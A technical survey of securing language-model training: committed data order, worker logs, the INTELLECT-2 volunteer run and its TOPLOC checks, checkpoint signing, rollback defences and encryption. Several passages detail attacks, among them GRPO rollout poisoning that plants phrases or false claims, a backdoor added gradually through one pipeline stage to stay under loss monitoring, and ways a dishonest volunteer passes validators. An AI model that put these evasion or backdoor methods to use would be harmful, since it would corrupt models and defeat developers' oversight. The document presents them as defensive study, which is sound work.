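To protect the order of the training data, a team can record the sampling code, the dataset's hash and the random seed before training starts. Anyone with these can later work out which examples belong in a given batch, such as batch 81,000. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness in their batches.

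An attacker who chooses the seed could try a million seeds and keep the one that produces the most harmful order. Several people can prevent this by each contributing a random number after the dataset is final and combining the numbers into a seed. Each person first submits a hash of their number, so that nobody can choose theirs after seeing the others. The team should also keep the seed secret during the run, because a public seed would help an attacker predict lopsided batches like those in *Game of Threads*. Publishing only the seed's hash before the run commits the team to the seed without revealing it.

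A worker that has the expected order can reject extra, repeated or out-of-place examples and detect missing ones. It can't detect an example whose contents have changed but whose name and position are the same, so it still needs the hashes.

Engineers sometimes rewind a training run or skip a batch that causes trouble, so the data order can differ from the original plan. The team would have to sign each change to the order, or an attacker could deliberately leave out data and pass that off as a repair.

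### Logging what workers read

A log lets the team compare the planned batches with what the workers used. At every step, just before the examples enter the model, each worker should record a hash of each example, the version of the weights it used, and the attempt number if the run has restarted. A log written by the loader could miss changes made after loading, and an altered sampler like the one alleged at ByteDance might record false entries.

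The log would be small. A batch of 4 million tokens, split into sequences of 4,096, contains about 980 sequences. At 32 bytes per hash, the log would grow by 31 KB per step, or about 14 GB over 450,000 steps. One full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is roughly 70 times as large as the whole log.

Checking the log against the hashes and the planned order reveals all five manipulations, but only after the model has trained on the data. Recording the version of the weights also exposes stale updates, which a fixed batch order would miss because a delayed worker may still have read the right examples. An attacker who controls a worker can write a false log, which is a particular problem when strangers supply the machines. The team can rerun part of the training to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded weights.

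### What a loss alarm misses

An alarm on the loss is the easiest protection to add, but it mainly catches attacks that disrupt training. The alarm would have to measure loss on data kept out of training. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole batches of CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was above 99% on its training images, higher than normal, but fell below 80% on new images. The team also needs to test the final checkpoint, because training may end without another measurement after an attack like *Game of Threads*.

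Backdoors are much harder to catch this way. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an approximate power law for how perplexity on clean text rises with the share of poisoned data. With 0.00016% of the data poisoned, the rise would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

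Measuring each document's loss separately could reveal the crudest poisoned documents, which contain random tokens. A model can't predict these tokens, so if they are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 200,000, its loss on them is about 12, compared with perhaps 2 or 3 for ordinary text. One document with 650 random tokens would raise the average loss of a 4-million-token batch by only about 0.0015, but its own loss would stand out. This method would work for the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' study, but probably not for Hu and colleagues' technical notes, which are ordinary prose.

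The table assumes that the attacker acts after the team has approved the data and doesn't control the workers doing the checks.

| Manipulation | Signed hashes | Batch order fixed in advance | Workers' logs | Loss alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | Caught | Caught | Caught afterwards | Only if they disrupt training |
| Changing examples | Caught | Missed | Caught afterwards | Only if they disrupt training |
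| Reordering | Missed | Caught | Caught afterwards | Sometimes, with held-out data |
| Dropping examples | Caught only if a file or block is missing | Caught | Caught afterwards | Rarely |
| Replaying examples | Missed | Caught | Caught afterwards | Rarely |

In reinforcement learning, nobody can approve or order the rollouts beforehand, because they are generated during the run. Each rollout server can instead sign and number its output like any other message, and include the prompt and the version of the weights. If a prompt has no answer, a rollout is missing. A compromised server can still sign a false rollout, so the trainer should recompute the scores of at least a random sample.

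## INTELLECT-2 and training on strangers' machines

A company that runs its own rollout servers can at least choose who has access to them. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect instead let anyone with suitable GPUs join its INTELLECT-2 run and generate rollouts for a language model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on the assumption that some volunteers would cheat.

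The volunteers did most of the computing, because generating rollouts took about four and a half times as much compute as training on them. A trusted cluster did all the training, and trusted validators decided which rollouts it would use. Volunteers never sent gradients or held the optimizer state, so they could influence the model only through the rollouts they submitted.

### One cycle of the run

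The model practised maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Each cycle went as follows:

1. The trainer published its newest weights, about 62 GB, through a set of relay servers. Reaching all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average.
2. Each volunteer's machine asked a central counter which training step still needed rollouts, then generated answers to the problems assigned to it.
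3. It uploaded a file with the answers, their scores and a proof of which model it had used.
4. A validator checked the file, usually within a minute. A file that passed joined the data queue. If a file failed, the system expelled the volunteer and imposed a penalty, which in such systems usually means forfeiting a deposit.
5. The trainer collected 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems, updated the weights eight times and published the result.

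The trainer kept working while the new weights were being sent out, so it learned from answers that were at least two cycles old. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, delays of up to four steps did not affect how well the model learned. An attacker would gain little by holding answers back longer, because the relays kept only the five latest checkpoints and the system usually rejected answers from older ones.

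### How SHARDCAST delivers checkpoints

Prime Intellect's delivery system, SHARDCAST, cuts each checkpoint into shards, and volunteers can download the first shards before the relays have received the last. The volunteer's machine reassembles the file, computes its hash and compares it with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, the machine discards the checkpoint and tries the next one, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. The check also protects honest volunteers, who could be penalized for using damaged weights.

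The relays distribute the trainer's hash as well as the weights, so volunteers have to trust the relays not to replace both. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting volunteers pass shards to each other, but this would have revealed their network addresses to one another and required more protection against attacks. A matching hash also doesn't rule out a backdoor that the model has already learned.

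SHARDCAST gives every volunteer a complete copy of the weights. Prime Intellect could accept this because it released the model to the public anyway. A company like Anthropic, which delayed a run to protect its weights, couldn't use volunteers this way.

### How TOPLOC recognises a model

A volunteer could save money by generating answers with a smaller model and claiming to have used the right one. TOPLOC, the proof in each uploaded file, is meant to detect this. For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to calculate the probabilities of the next token. The hidden state depends on the model's weights and all the text so far, so it can be used to identify the model.

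*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the 128 largest values in the hidden state, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects these least. An ordinary hash of the hidden state would not work, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently and any difference changes the hash. TOPLOC stores the positions and values as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model.

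The validator runs the correct model over the finished answer and computes the same values. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The validator then compares the two sets of values, allowing for small differences. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents out of 128 if the mantissas are also close enough on average.

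Ong and colleagues tested this on four language models. Honest answers had at most 28 mismatches, even when the volunteer and the validator used different GPUs or software. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, the answers had at least 67, and when they used the wrong model, at least 125. TOPLOC had no errors in these tests, and creating the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2 volunteers' machines by only about 1%.

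### What a passing check doesn't establish

TOPLOC shows that the right model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A dishonest volunteer can write an answer by hand, or generate it with a model that needs less computing, then run the right model over it once to produce a valid proof. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how likely the right model was to choose each token. Too many unlikely tokens suggested that the answer came from another source. Because volunteers could save computing by cutting answers short, the validators also rejected answers that ended where the right model was unlikely to stop. Someone who writes a false answer using likely tokens can still pass both checks.

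Ong and colleagues say that TOPLOC may also miss small changes, such as slight fine-tuning of the model or a minor edit to the prompt, and that it only narrowly distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

The scores were probably a bigger weakness. Volunteers' machines ran the scoring programs, and validators checked that the reported scores were within the permitted range. None of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list recalculates a score, so a volunteer could apparently have reported a 1 for a wrong answer. Recalculating would take little computation for maths problems, where a program only has to compare two answers. Validators did check that volunteers had answered their assigned problems, so volunteers couldn't choose easy ones.

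Validators also saved time by checking only a random part of the submitted data. If they checked 10% of files, a volunteer who submitted 20 bad ones would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding detection. Those odds would deter someone who wanted to earn money, but a saboteur might accept losing a deposit. There appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning the INTELLECT-2 run.

### Correct answers with something added

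A rollout can pass every check on its score and still teach the model something harmful. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed this with GRPO, the training method that INTELLECT-2 used in modified form. GRPO collects a group of answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group contains three answers from an attacker, all correct, and nine from honest machines, three of them correct. The six correct answers score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and each correct answer has an advantage of +1. If the attacker's answers all begin with the same irrelevant phrase, half the answers that the model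 learns to imitate contain it.

Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen-2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which shared their answers. One copy was malicious and supplied 25% of the answers. The table shows how often the honest copies picked up the behaviour and how two defences performed.

| What the attacker taught | Success without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
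| Inserting the phrase "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claiming that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Didn't stop it | Stopped it after about 50 rounds |
| Loading an outside code library that an attacker could control | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it |

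The attacks also worked on a 3-billion-parameter model. Attackers didn't need to know the correct answers, because they could generate several solutions and use the most common answer.

When all the machines answered the same problems, attackers who made up a very small share of them failed, because honest answers outnumbered theirs in every group. When each machine answered its own problems, a small share of attackers was almost as effective as a large one, because each attacker wrote every answer in its group. INTELLECT-2's volunteers reported advantages along with scores, which suggests that each of them also wrote whole groups. Blagoev and colleagues tested only their own set-up, so their results don't show whether these attacks would have got past INTELLECT-2's validators.

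### Checking the tokens or asking a judge

The token check rejects an answer if any token is outside the 50 that the shared model ranks as most likely at that point. It stops an odd phrase but accepts "2 + 2 = 5", because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also requires all the machines to have the same model.

The judge was a separate language model with 14 billion parameters, which read each answer and set its score to zero if it seemed malicious. It accepted less than 4% of the answers with an inserted phrase when it reasoned step by step, but 86% when it had to give its verdict immediately. It also rejected about a quarter of good solutions, which wastes honest volunteers' work. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted more of the good solutions, but also 37% of those with the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the maths. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test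 attackers who write answers specifically to fool the judge.

Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the shared model. The attacker generated 80 answers to each problem and submitted the longest correct one. INTELLECT-2 might have resisted this attack better, because it gave each answer a target length and deducted 0.0003 points for every token above or below that target. A correct answer earned 1 point but would lose 0.6 points if it was 2,000 tokens too long.

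A stronger check would be for a validator to regenerate the answer. If every machine's arithmetic gave exactly the same results and the coordinator assigned the random seed, the validator could reproduce an honest answer token by token and reject any that differed. As with the order of the data, an attacker must not be able to choose the seed. Blagoev and colleagues suggest exact reproduction as future work.

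### A backdoor from one part of the model

Volunteers can also train parts of the model themselves. A common method is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a stage, a few consecutive layers of the model. Each stage passes its outputs, called activations, to the next, and gradients travel back. A machine in the middle has access to neither the original text nor the model's answers, so it might seem to have little control over what the model learns.

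Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controlled only one middle stage of a model could plant a backdoor. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four equal stages and gave the attacker the second. Honest participants ran the other three, fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

Before the real run, the attacker took a private copy of the original model and trained only their own stage, teaching the model to answer harmful requests when the prompt ended with a trigger word and to behave normally otherwise. They then calculated the difference between the trained stage's weights and the original ones. During the real run, they added this difference to their stage's weights a tenth at a time.

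With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of harmful requests. A model fine-tuned without the attack answered about 20%, because fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. The attack added its changes gradually, which hardly affected the loss on the finance data. Adding them all at once caused a visible jump.

Ersoy and colleagues tested only one defence, which was further safety training on the finished model. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests, although the same training removed a version added all at once. The attacker had to know the starting model and which layers they would hold. Gensyn, where some of the researchers work, argues in its post *Backdoor in the Middle* that knowing the starting model is realistic because volunteers can only train models whose weights they receive. An attacker who didn't know their layers could prepare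 changes for every possible stage. The result comes from one small model, and a stage holding a smaller share of a larger model might have less influence.

### Why robust averaging doesn't transfer

Researchers have studied dishonest workers for years, but mostly in data parallelism, where every worker has the same weights and a coordinator can compare their gradients. Suppose five workers report gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50 for one weight. The average is −9.2, which would push the weight the wrong way, but the median is 1.0. More elaborate methods work on the whole gradient. Krum, for example, picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours.

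These methods need a majority of honest workers, and they work less well when workers have very different data. They also do little against an attacker whose gradients look ordinary. A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, and an attacker could spread the resulting gradients over many steps.

*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a more basic problem with pipelines. In a single pipeline, a stage receives activations only from the stage before it, so it has nothing to compare them with. If the activations are false, the stage processes them as usual and passes on the error.

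When several pipelines run side by side, each stage has counterparts in the others, but they process different text. Activations vary with the text more than gradients do, so unusual activations may just come from an unusual document. Replacing them with an average would discard information that the next stage needs. A full check also has to cover every exchange between stages, whereas a data-parallel coordinator needs to compare gradients only once per step.

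Comparing gradients also wouldn't expose the attacker Ersoy and colleagues describe, who altered weights directly. If other workers held copies of the same stage, comparing hashes of their weights might reveal the change, but a dishonest worker could report the expected hash while using different weights.

Repeating every stage's work on a second machine would catch many false results, but it would use about half the computing power, which might cancel out the saving from using volunteers' machines.

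### SENTINEL

Checking for messages that differ from what a stage normally sends takes less compute than repeating the stage's computation. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages and routes all activations and gradients through them. A verifier keeps a running average of the messages from all the workers at a stage, much as Adam does with gradients, and measures how far each new message is from that average.

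SENTINEL uses four distance measures because different attacks show up in different ones. For each measure, the verifier calculates the median and the spread of the middle half of recent honest distances. If that half runs from 1.0 to 1.2 and the median is 1.1, a typical rule would flag anything outside 0.8 to 1.4. SENTINEL widens or narrows the range during training to keep false alarms rare. It removes a worker immediately for going far outside the range and bans a worker after its fifth smaller violation. If one stage sends false activations, later verifiers ignore the resulting anomalies so that they don't blame honest workers.

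Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks that replaced messages with zeros or random numbers, flipped their signs, added noise, or sent old messages again. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged workers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model size and attack | Malicious workers in attacked stages | F1 score |
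|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, one attack on activations at a time | 25% | 88–100% |
| 0.6 billion, one attack on gradients at a time | 25% | 0% for four attacks, 86–100% for the others |
| 0.6 billion, mixed attacks on three datasets | 37.5% | 87–90% |
| 1.2 billion, one attack on activations at a time | 37.5% | 0–100% |
| 4 billion, mixed attacks on activations | 37.5% | 79.6% |

According to the paper's conclusion, SENTINEL's F1 scores were consistently above 85% in experiments with models of up to 4 billion parameters, but its score was below 85% with the largest model. In that test, which used 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the malicious ones. It still limited the damage, since the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

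The four attacks that scored 0% all flipped the signs of some or all of the gradients, and they were fairly harmless, raising the smallest model's loss from about 3.82 to at most 3.99. By comparison, sending zeros instead of activations raised it to 11.76 when SENTINEL was off. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can shift the result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. This fits their tests, in which the most damaging attacks were generally the easiest to detect.

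False alarms were a problem in one test on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, where attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. SENTINEL caught every attacker, but it also flagged five honest workers for every three attackers, a precision of 37.5%.

### What SENTINEL assumes

SENTINEL needs honest workers at the first and last stages, an initial period with no attackers (1,000 steps in most tests) and an honest majority at every other stage. The last condition can easily fail if attackers are distributed at random. The main tests had 16 stages with eight workers each, and the researchers placed exactly two attackers in each attacked stage. If 32 attackers had instead been placed at random among the 128 workers, the chance of at least one stage having four or more, leaving it without an honest majority, would have been above 80%.

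An honest majority is more likely when each stage has more workers. With 100 workers at each of 16 stages, the researchers' formula gives at least a 99% probability of an honest majority at every stage, as long as no more than about 31% of all workers are malicious. Attackers who can register many machines under different names could still exceed that share.

SENTINEL doesn't check the step in which workers at the same stage combine their weight gradients. Robust averaging can cover that step because those workers hold the same part of the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried Krum and a related method alongside SENTINEL and found no significant effect on how well the model learned.

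The SENTINEL paper leaves backdoors and membership inference open. Its proof limits how far an attack can disrupt training, but a backdoor needn't disrupt training at all. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker changed the weights gradually and left the loss almost unchanged, so the activations on ordinary text may also have stayed close to the running average. Nobody seems to have tested SENTINEL against that attack.

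*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a direct test for backdoors when each participant trains a separate adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model. The tested backdoor made the model refuse requests that contained a trigger. Other participants don't know the trigger, so they choose their own word, show the model an example of refusing when that word appears, and see how readily it copies the example. With the word "the", a backdoored adapter refused 60% of test prompts in the first round, compared with 6.7% for a clean one. By the thirteenth round, the backdoored adapter's rate fell to between 17% and 43%, depending on the word, which made the test less effective.

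## Recommended practice for storing and restoring checkpoints

Most companies train on clusters they own or rent, so they don't have to give every checkpoint to strangers as Prime Intellect did. They still have to keep checkpoints in storage that several people and programs can reach, and trust them when restoring after a crash. Amazon publishes security advice on doing this with managed tiered checkpointing, a feature of SageMaker HyperPod, its service for running large training clusters. The feature has been generally available since September 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025).

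### Amazon's advice

AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a feature that saves a run's checkpoints to the ordinary memory of the cluster's machines, which copy them to neighbouring machines in case one fails. Less often, the run also saves to a bucket in S3, Amazon's storage service. The example code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 steps and to S3 every 50. After a crash, the run loads the latest available checkpoint unless an engineer specifies a step.

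The software uses pickle to read the copies in S3. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that the bucket is therefore part of the cluster's "trust boundary", because anyone who can write to it could plant a file that runs code on the training machines when the cluster loads it.

AWS recommends limiting access to checkpoint buckets to the users and roles that belong to the cluster, setting bucket policies that block everyone else, and logging who reads and writes. It also advises care with bucket names to avoid hijacking. Amazon's customers have traditionally shared one set of names, so if a company deletes a bucket that an old script still refers to, a stranger could register the name and supply the script with checkpoints.

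The feature also opens nine network ports on every machine so that the machines can synchronise checkpoint data. An intruder who reached these ports could presumably interfere with a checkpoint that had never been in S3, and an S3 bucket policy would not prevent this. SageMaker restricts access to the ports by default, and AWS recommends keeping those restrictions.

The guide's introduction lists S3 encryption among its topics, but the guide gives no advice on it and does not mention signatures. Its advice is sensible but covers only how to keep attackers out of the bucket. IBM's testers got into storage with keys that did not let them change anything in SageMaker itself, so a careful team also needs a way to detect tampering after someone has got in.

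### Why a checksum stored beside the file isn't enough

If a run saves each shard and its hash in the same folder, a worker can use the hash to detect a disk fault. But an attacker who can write to the folder can replace both the shard and the hash, and the worker's check will still pass. Microsoft's leaked link gave write access to an entire storage account, so it would have let an attacker do this.

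Checksums are very good at catching accidental damage. In *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS*, Jeon (2025) saved 1,600 tiny checkpoints on a Mac and damaged 1,200 of them. The checks caught all 400 with flipped bits, all 400 that were cut short, and 399 of the 400 with a stretch overwritten by zeros. They raised no false alarms on the 400 undamaged checkpoints. In the one they missed, the zeros most likely replaced other zeros and left the file unchanged, since changing even a single bit changes a file's hash.

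Jeon's program would have accepted a damaged file if someone had rewritten its stored hash to match, which nobody did in these tests. The program also loads each file before comparing its hash, so with an unrestricted pickle loader, a malicious file could run its code before the program rejected it.

A signature solves the first problem because an attacker without the secret key can't sign the new hash. Workers must get the matching public key from somewhere the attacker can't write, such as the container image. If the public key is in the bucket, the attacker can replace it too.

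### Saving a checkpoint

The following procedure combines advice from several sources, with some inference about how to fit it together. It relies on a manifest, which is a signed list of the files in a checkpoint and their hashes, along with the training run and step.

1. Each worker hashes its shard while the data is still in its own memory, so the hash describes what the worker meant to save.
2. The worker encrypts the shard and writes it to a temporary folder, then waits for the storage system to confirm that the data is safe.
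3. A coordinating process collects the hashes, checks that every worker has reported, and lists them in the manifest along with the hash of the previous manifest.
4. A separate signing service checks that the request comes from this run and signs the manifest.
5. The coordinator publishes the checkpoint by moving everything to its final location, with the manifest last.
6. It records the step and the manifest's hash in another system as the newest checkpoint.

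Hashing a checkpoint is faster when the workers share the job. At 1 GB per second, one process would need more than 16 minutes to hash a 980 GB checkpoint. If 500 workers each hash their own part of about 2 GB in parallel, it takes about two seconds.

Publishing a checkpoint must be atomic, meaning that other programs find either the complete checkpoint or none of it. On an ordinary file system, renaming the temporary folder achieves this. S3 can't rename a folder in a single operation, so the software has to ignore any folder without a valid manifest. Jeon used a similar design, in which a small final file contains the manifest's hash and marks the save as complete.

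Waiting for the disk takes extra time, which Jeon measured:

| How the program saved | Typical save | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Without waiting | 2.47 ms | 3.02 ms |
| Waiting for the files | 3.87 ms (57% longer) | 6.30 ms (108% longer) |
| Waiting for the files and the folder's list of names | 4.55 ms (84% longer) | 20.27 ms (571% longer) |

Twenty milliseconds hardly matters in a run that saves every half hour, even though the percentages look bad. But Jeon's checkpoints were only about 192 KB, and the results could be different for a terabyte sent over a network.

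Jeon also killed the program during 430 saves of the fastest kind, and none produced a usable checkpoint. That failure rate overstates the danger, because every crash came before the save had finished. Jeon didn't run crash tests on the two slower kinds, relying instead on earlier file-system research. The study therefore shows how much slower the safer methods were on one laptop, but not how much they help.

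### Restoring a checkpoint

To restore a checkpoint, each worker repeats the checks before it interprets any of the data:

1. It gets the newest step and the manifest's hash from the separate record.
2. It downloads the manifest and checks its hash, its signature and the name of the run.
3. It downloads only the files on the list, decrypts them and compares their hashes.
4. If everything matches, it loads the checkpoint from the copy in memory that it has just checked.

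The last step is to close the small gap between verifying a checkpoint and loading it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it. The sample code in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this and stops if the check fails, but it then reopens the file to load it, so an attacker with good timing could swap the file in between. Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025) checks models as they arrive in GPU memory, either whole or one layer at a time, which leaves an attacker less opportunity.

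Workers should still use a restricted loader or a format without code, in case someone steals the signing key.

Teams also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Jeon's program marks the checkpoint as corrupt and automatically tries the next-oldest one. This is convenient after a disk fault but lets an attacker return a run to an earlier state by damaging its newest checkpoint. A safer program would first try another copy of the same checkpoint and, if that failed too, stop and alert an engineer. With 4,096 GPUs at $3 an hour each, every hour of waiting costs about $12,000, so somebody needs to be on call.

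Jobs that rearrange checkpoints need the same care, because the new files have new hashes. CoSAI recommends that whoever derives one model from another verify the original and sign the result. A job that turns eight shards into six could also verify the old shards and sign the new ones, and name the old manifest in the new one so that engineers can trace the files back to the original checkpoint.

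### Rollback attacks

An old checkpoint with a genuine signature passes every check on its contents. *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020) gives an example with shared files. Bob revokes Alice's permission to edit a file, but she has kept the old header, which lists her as an editor. She puts it back, and because Bob's signature on it is still valid, she can edit the file again.

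An attacker who swaps in an older checkpoint at every restart can keep a training run from ever finishing. The older checkpoint could also be one the team rejected after discovering poisoned data. If the run uses differential privacy, restoring an old state could let the software use the same privacy budget twice.

The weak point in restoring a checkpoint is how the software finds the newest one. NVIDIA's library relies on a link stored beside the checkpoints, so anyone who can change the link can choose where the run resumes. Amazon's loader uses the checkpoint from the latest step available, so deleting the newest checkpoint from S3 might make the run resume from an older one if the copies in memory are also gone.

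*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains why a program can't detect by itself, after a crash, that an attacker has replaced its files with older versions. While the program is running, it can keep hashes of its files in memory and use them to notice an old version. A crash erases that memory, and an attacker can roll back any hashes on the disk together with the files, so the restarted program can't tell the attack from an ordinary crash.

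The remedy is to keep a record of the newest state somewhere the attacker can't change. Researchers have proposed several versions:

- *Fidelius* (2018) keeps a revision number on a separate server and compares it with the number in the reloaded data.
- *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes a trusted counter that can only go up, combined with a hash of the current data.
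- *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, links its saved states in a chain of hashes. It resumes only if the latest hash matches a copy held outside the saved state.

For a large run, the record could be a small database in a different cloud account, with different administrators. It should contain the manifest's hash as well as the step, because a run that rewinds reaches the same step twice with different weights. The database should also reject updates that move the record to an earlier step. K2-Horizon's engineers rewound their run deliberately, so a team like theirs would need a way to authorise exceptions, preferably with two people's approval.

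The coordinator should update the record only after it has published the checkpoint. If it crashes between the two steps, the run restarts from the previous checkpoint and loses one interval of work. If it updated the record first, a crash could leave the record pointing to a checkpoint that doesn't exist, and the run wouldn't start.

A record can be used to detect a rollback but not to bring back a missing checkpoint. Chu and colleagues therefore built a system that copies disk writes to other machines and restores them after an attack. It added at most 19% overhead in most of their tests on databases and file systems, but cut throughput by 71% in a test that simulated a busy mail server. Finished checkpoints never change, so keeping a second copy in another account is a simpler way to get much the same protection.

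### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption hides the contents of a file, but some methods don't reveal whether anyone has changed it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that the software computes from the encrypted data and the secret key. If an attacker changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. AES-GCM is a common example.

Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, designed encrypted checkpoints for an AI chip made by the British company Graphcore. Their software splits a checkpoint into pieces of up to 1 KB and gives each a label identifying the checkpoint, the chip, the processor core and the piece's position. On restoring, each core computes which label should come next and rejects any other, so an attacker can't substitute a genuine piece from another checkpoint. The system also uses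 a new key each time the run resumes. But Vaswani and colleagues left rollback attacks out of scope, and their prototype couldn't yet resume securely, so the restore half was untested.

A cloud team would normally keep its main key in a key service such as Amazon's KMS, which encrypts and decrypts with the key without releasing it. For each checkpoint, the team's software generates a new key, encrypts the files with it, has the service encrypt that key with the main one, and stores the encrypted key beside the files. To restore the checkpoint, a job sends the encrypted key to the service for decryption. The service checks the job's identity and logs the request. A thief who steals one checkpoint's key can read only that checkpoint, and someone who tries to read all 90 of a run's permanent checkpoints leaves 90 entries in the log.

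Storage services also encrypt files by default, but this protects mainly against someone who steals the disks, because the service decrypts each file for anyone with permission to read it. Microsoft's leaked link gave strangers readable files even though Azure encrypts stored data. Customers who use their own key can require readers to have permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. AWS notes that SageMaker uses S3's default key for a training job if the customer doesn't choose one. Since August 2025, HyperPod customers have also been able to use their own keys for the clusters' disks (AWS, *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes*, 2025).

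Even strong encryption doesn't protect a checkpoint if the key is easy to find. MindSpore's *Model Encryption Protection*, a guide to an older version of Huawei's training framework, shows how to encrypt checkpoints with AES-GCM, but its example puts the key in the training script. Anyone who copied that example would give the key to everyone with access to the code. Attackers may be able to get that access too, as IBM's testers reached one client's training code with a single stolen token.

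Process images need encryption at least as much as checkpoints do, because they can contain passwords and keys. In a conference talk abstract, Stoyanov (2025) describes encrypting these images for distributed training jobs.

None of this stops an attacker who controls a job that is allowed to decrypt checkpoints. The key service recognises the job and releases the key, and the log shows a normal restore. The attacker may not need the checkpoint, since the current weights are already unencrypted in the job's memory. The team can at least keep older checkpoints out of reach. A worker can generate a random key, encrypt the checkpoint with it, encrypt that key with a public key, and then erase the unencrypted copy of the random key. Only the key service holds the matching secret key, so the job can't read back the checkpoints it has saved without a request to the service.

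### Separate permissions and write-once storage

AWS's set-up guide gives a training job permission both to read and to write checkpoints. The job does need both, but it doesn't need to change old files. A stricter arrangement might look like this:

| Who | Allowed to | Not allowed to |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read the checkpoint it resumes from and create new ones | Overwrite, delete or read other checkpoints |
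| Evaluation job | Read copies that contain only weights | Write to checkpoint storage |
| Signing service | Sign manifests for a named run | Read or change shards |
| Clean-up service | Delete checkpoints after a set period | Read or create them |
| Engineers | Get temporary access with a colleague's approval | Keep permanent access |

Using separate accounts limits what an attacker can do with one stolen credential, but it adds accounts to manage, and a mistake in the settings could stop a run from restarting.

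Write-once storage goes further by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. S3 offers this through Object Lock, and in its strictest mode even the account's owner can't remove a locked file early. This would have stopped an attacker like Wang, who deleted 89 TB of another department's files. But Object Lock protects each version of a file separately, so someone with write access can still upload a new version under the same name, and a program that requests the file by name will get the new one. The team can avoid loading the wrong version by recording each file's version identifier in the manifest and requesting that version.

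Keeping every checkpoint locked would be expensive. A run of 450,000 steps that saves every 250 steps produces 1,800 checkpoints, or about 1.8 PB at 980 GB each. Locking each checkpoint for three days is more manageable. If the run lasts 90 days, about 60 checkpoints are locked at a time, taking up about 59 TB. The team can lock a few milestone checkpoints for longer.

### What to keep and what to delete

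Every old checkpoint is another set of weights that could be stolen, which is a reason to delete most of them. But a team that discovers tampering needs a checkpoint from before it began. Tian's former colleagues say the altered code went unnoticed for more than four months, so a team that kept only the last month of checkpoints would have had no clean one to restore. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few milestone checkpoints and store their keys in a service that neither training nor evaluation jobs can use.

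Evaluation jobs can usually run on a copy of the weights alone, without the optimizer state, the random-number state or any buffered training examples. This protects the training data better than the model, because the copy still contains the weights, which most thieves want.

When an encrypted file has copies in several places, deleting its encryption key can be easier than finding every copy, and it makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. This also works for files in write-once storage, which the team couldn't otherwise delete if someone asked it to remove their personal data. But it doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, or later checkpoints trained on the same data.

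Anyone with permission to delete the encryption keys can destroy all the checkpoints at once. Amazon's key management service delays deletions by at least a week, which gives customers time to cancel a malicious one.

### Slowing down a thief and practising a restore

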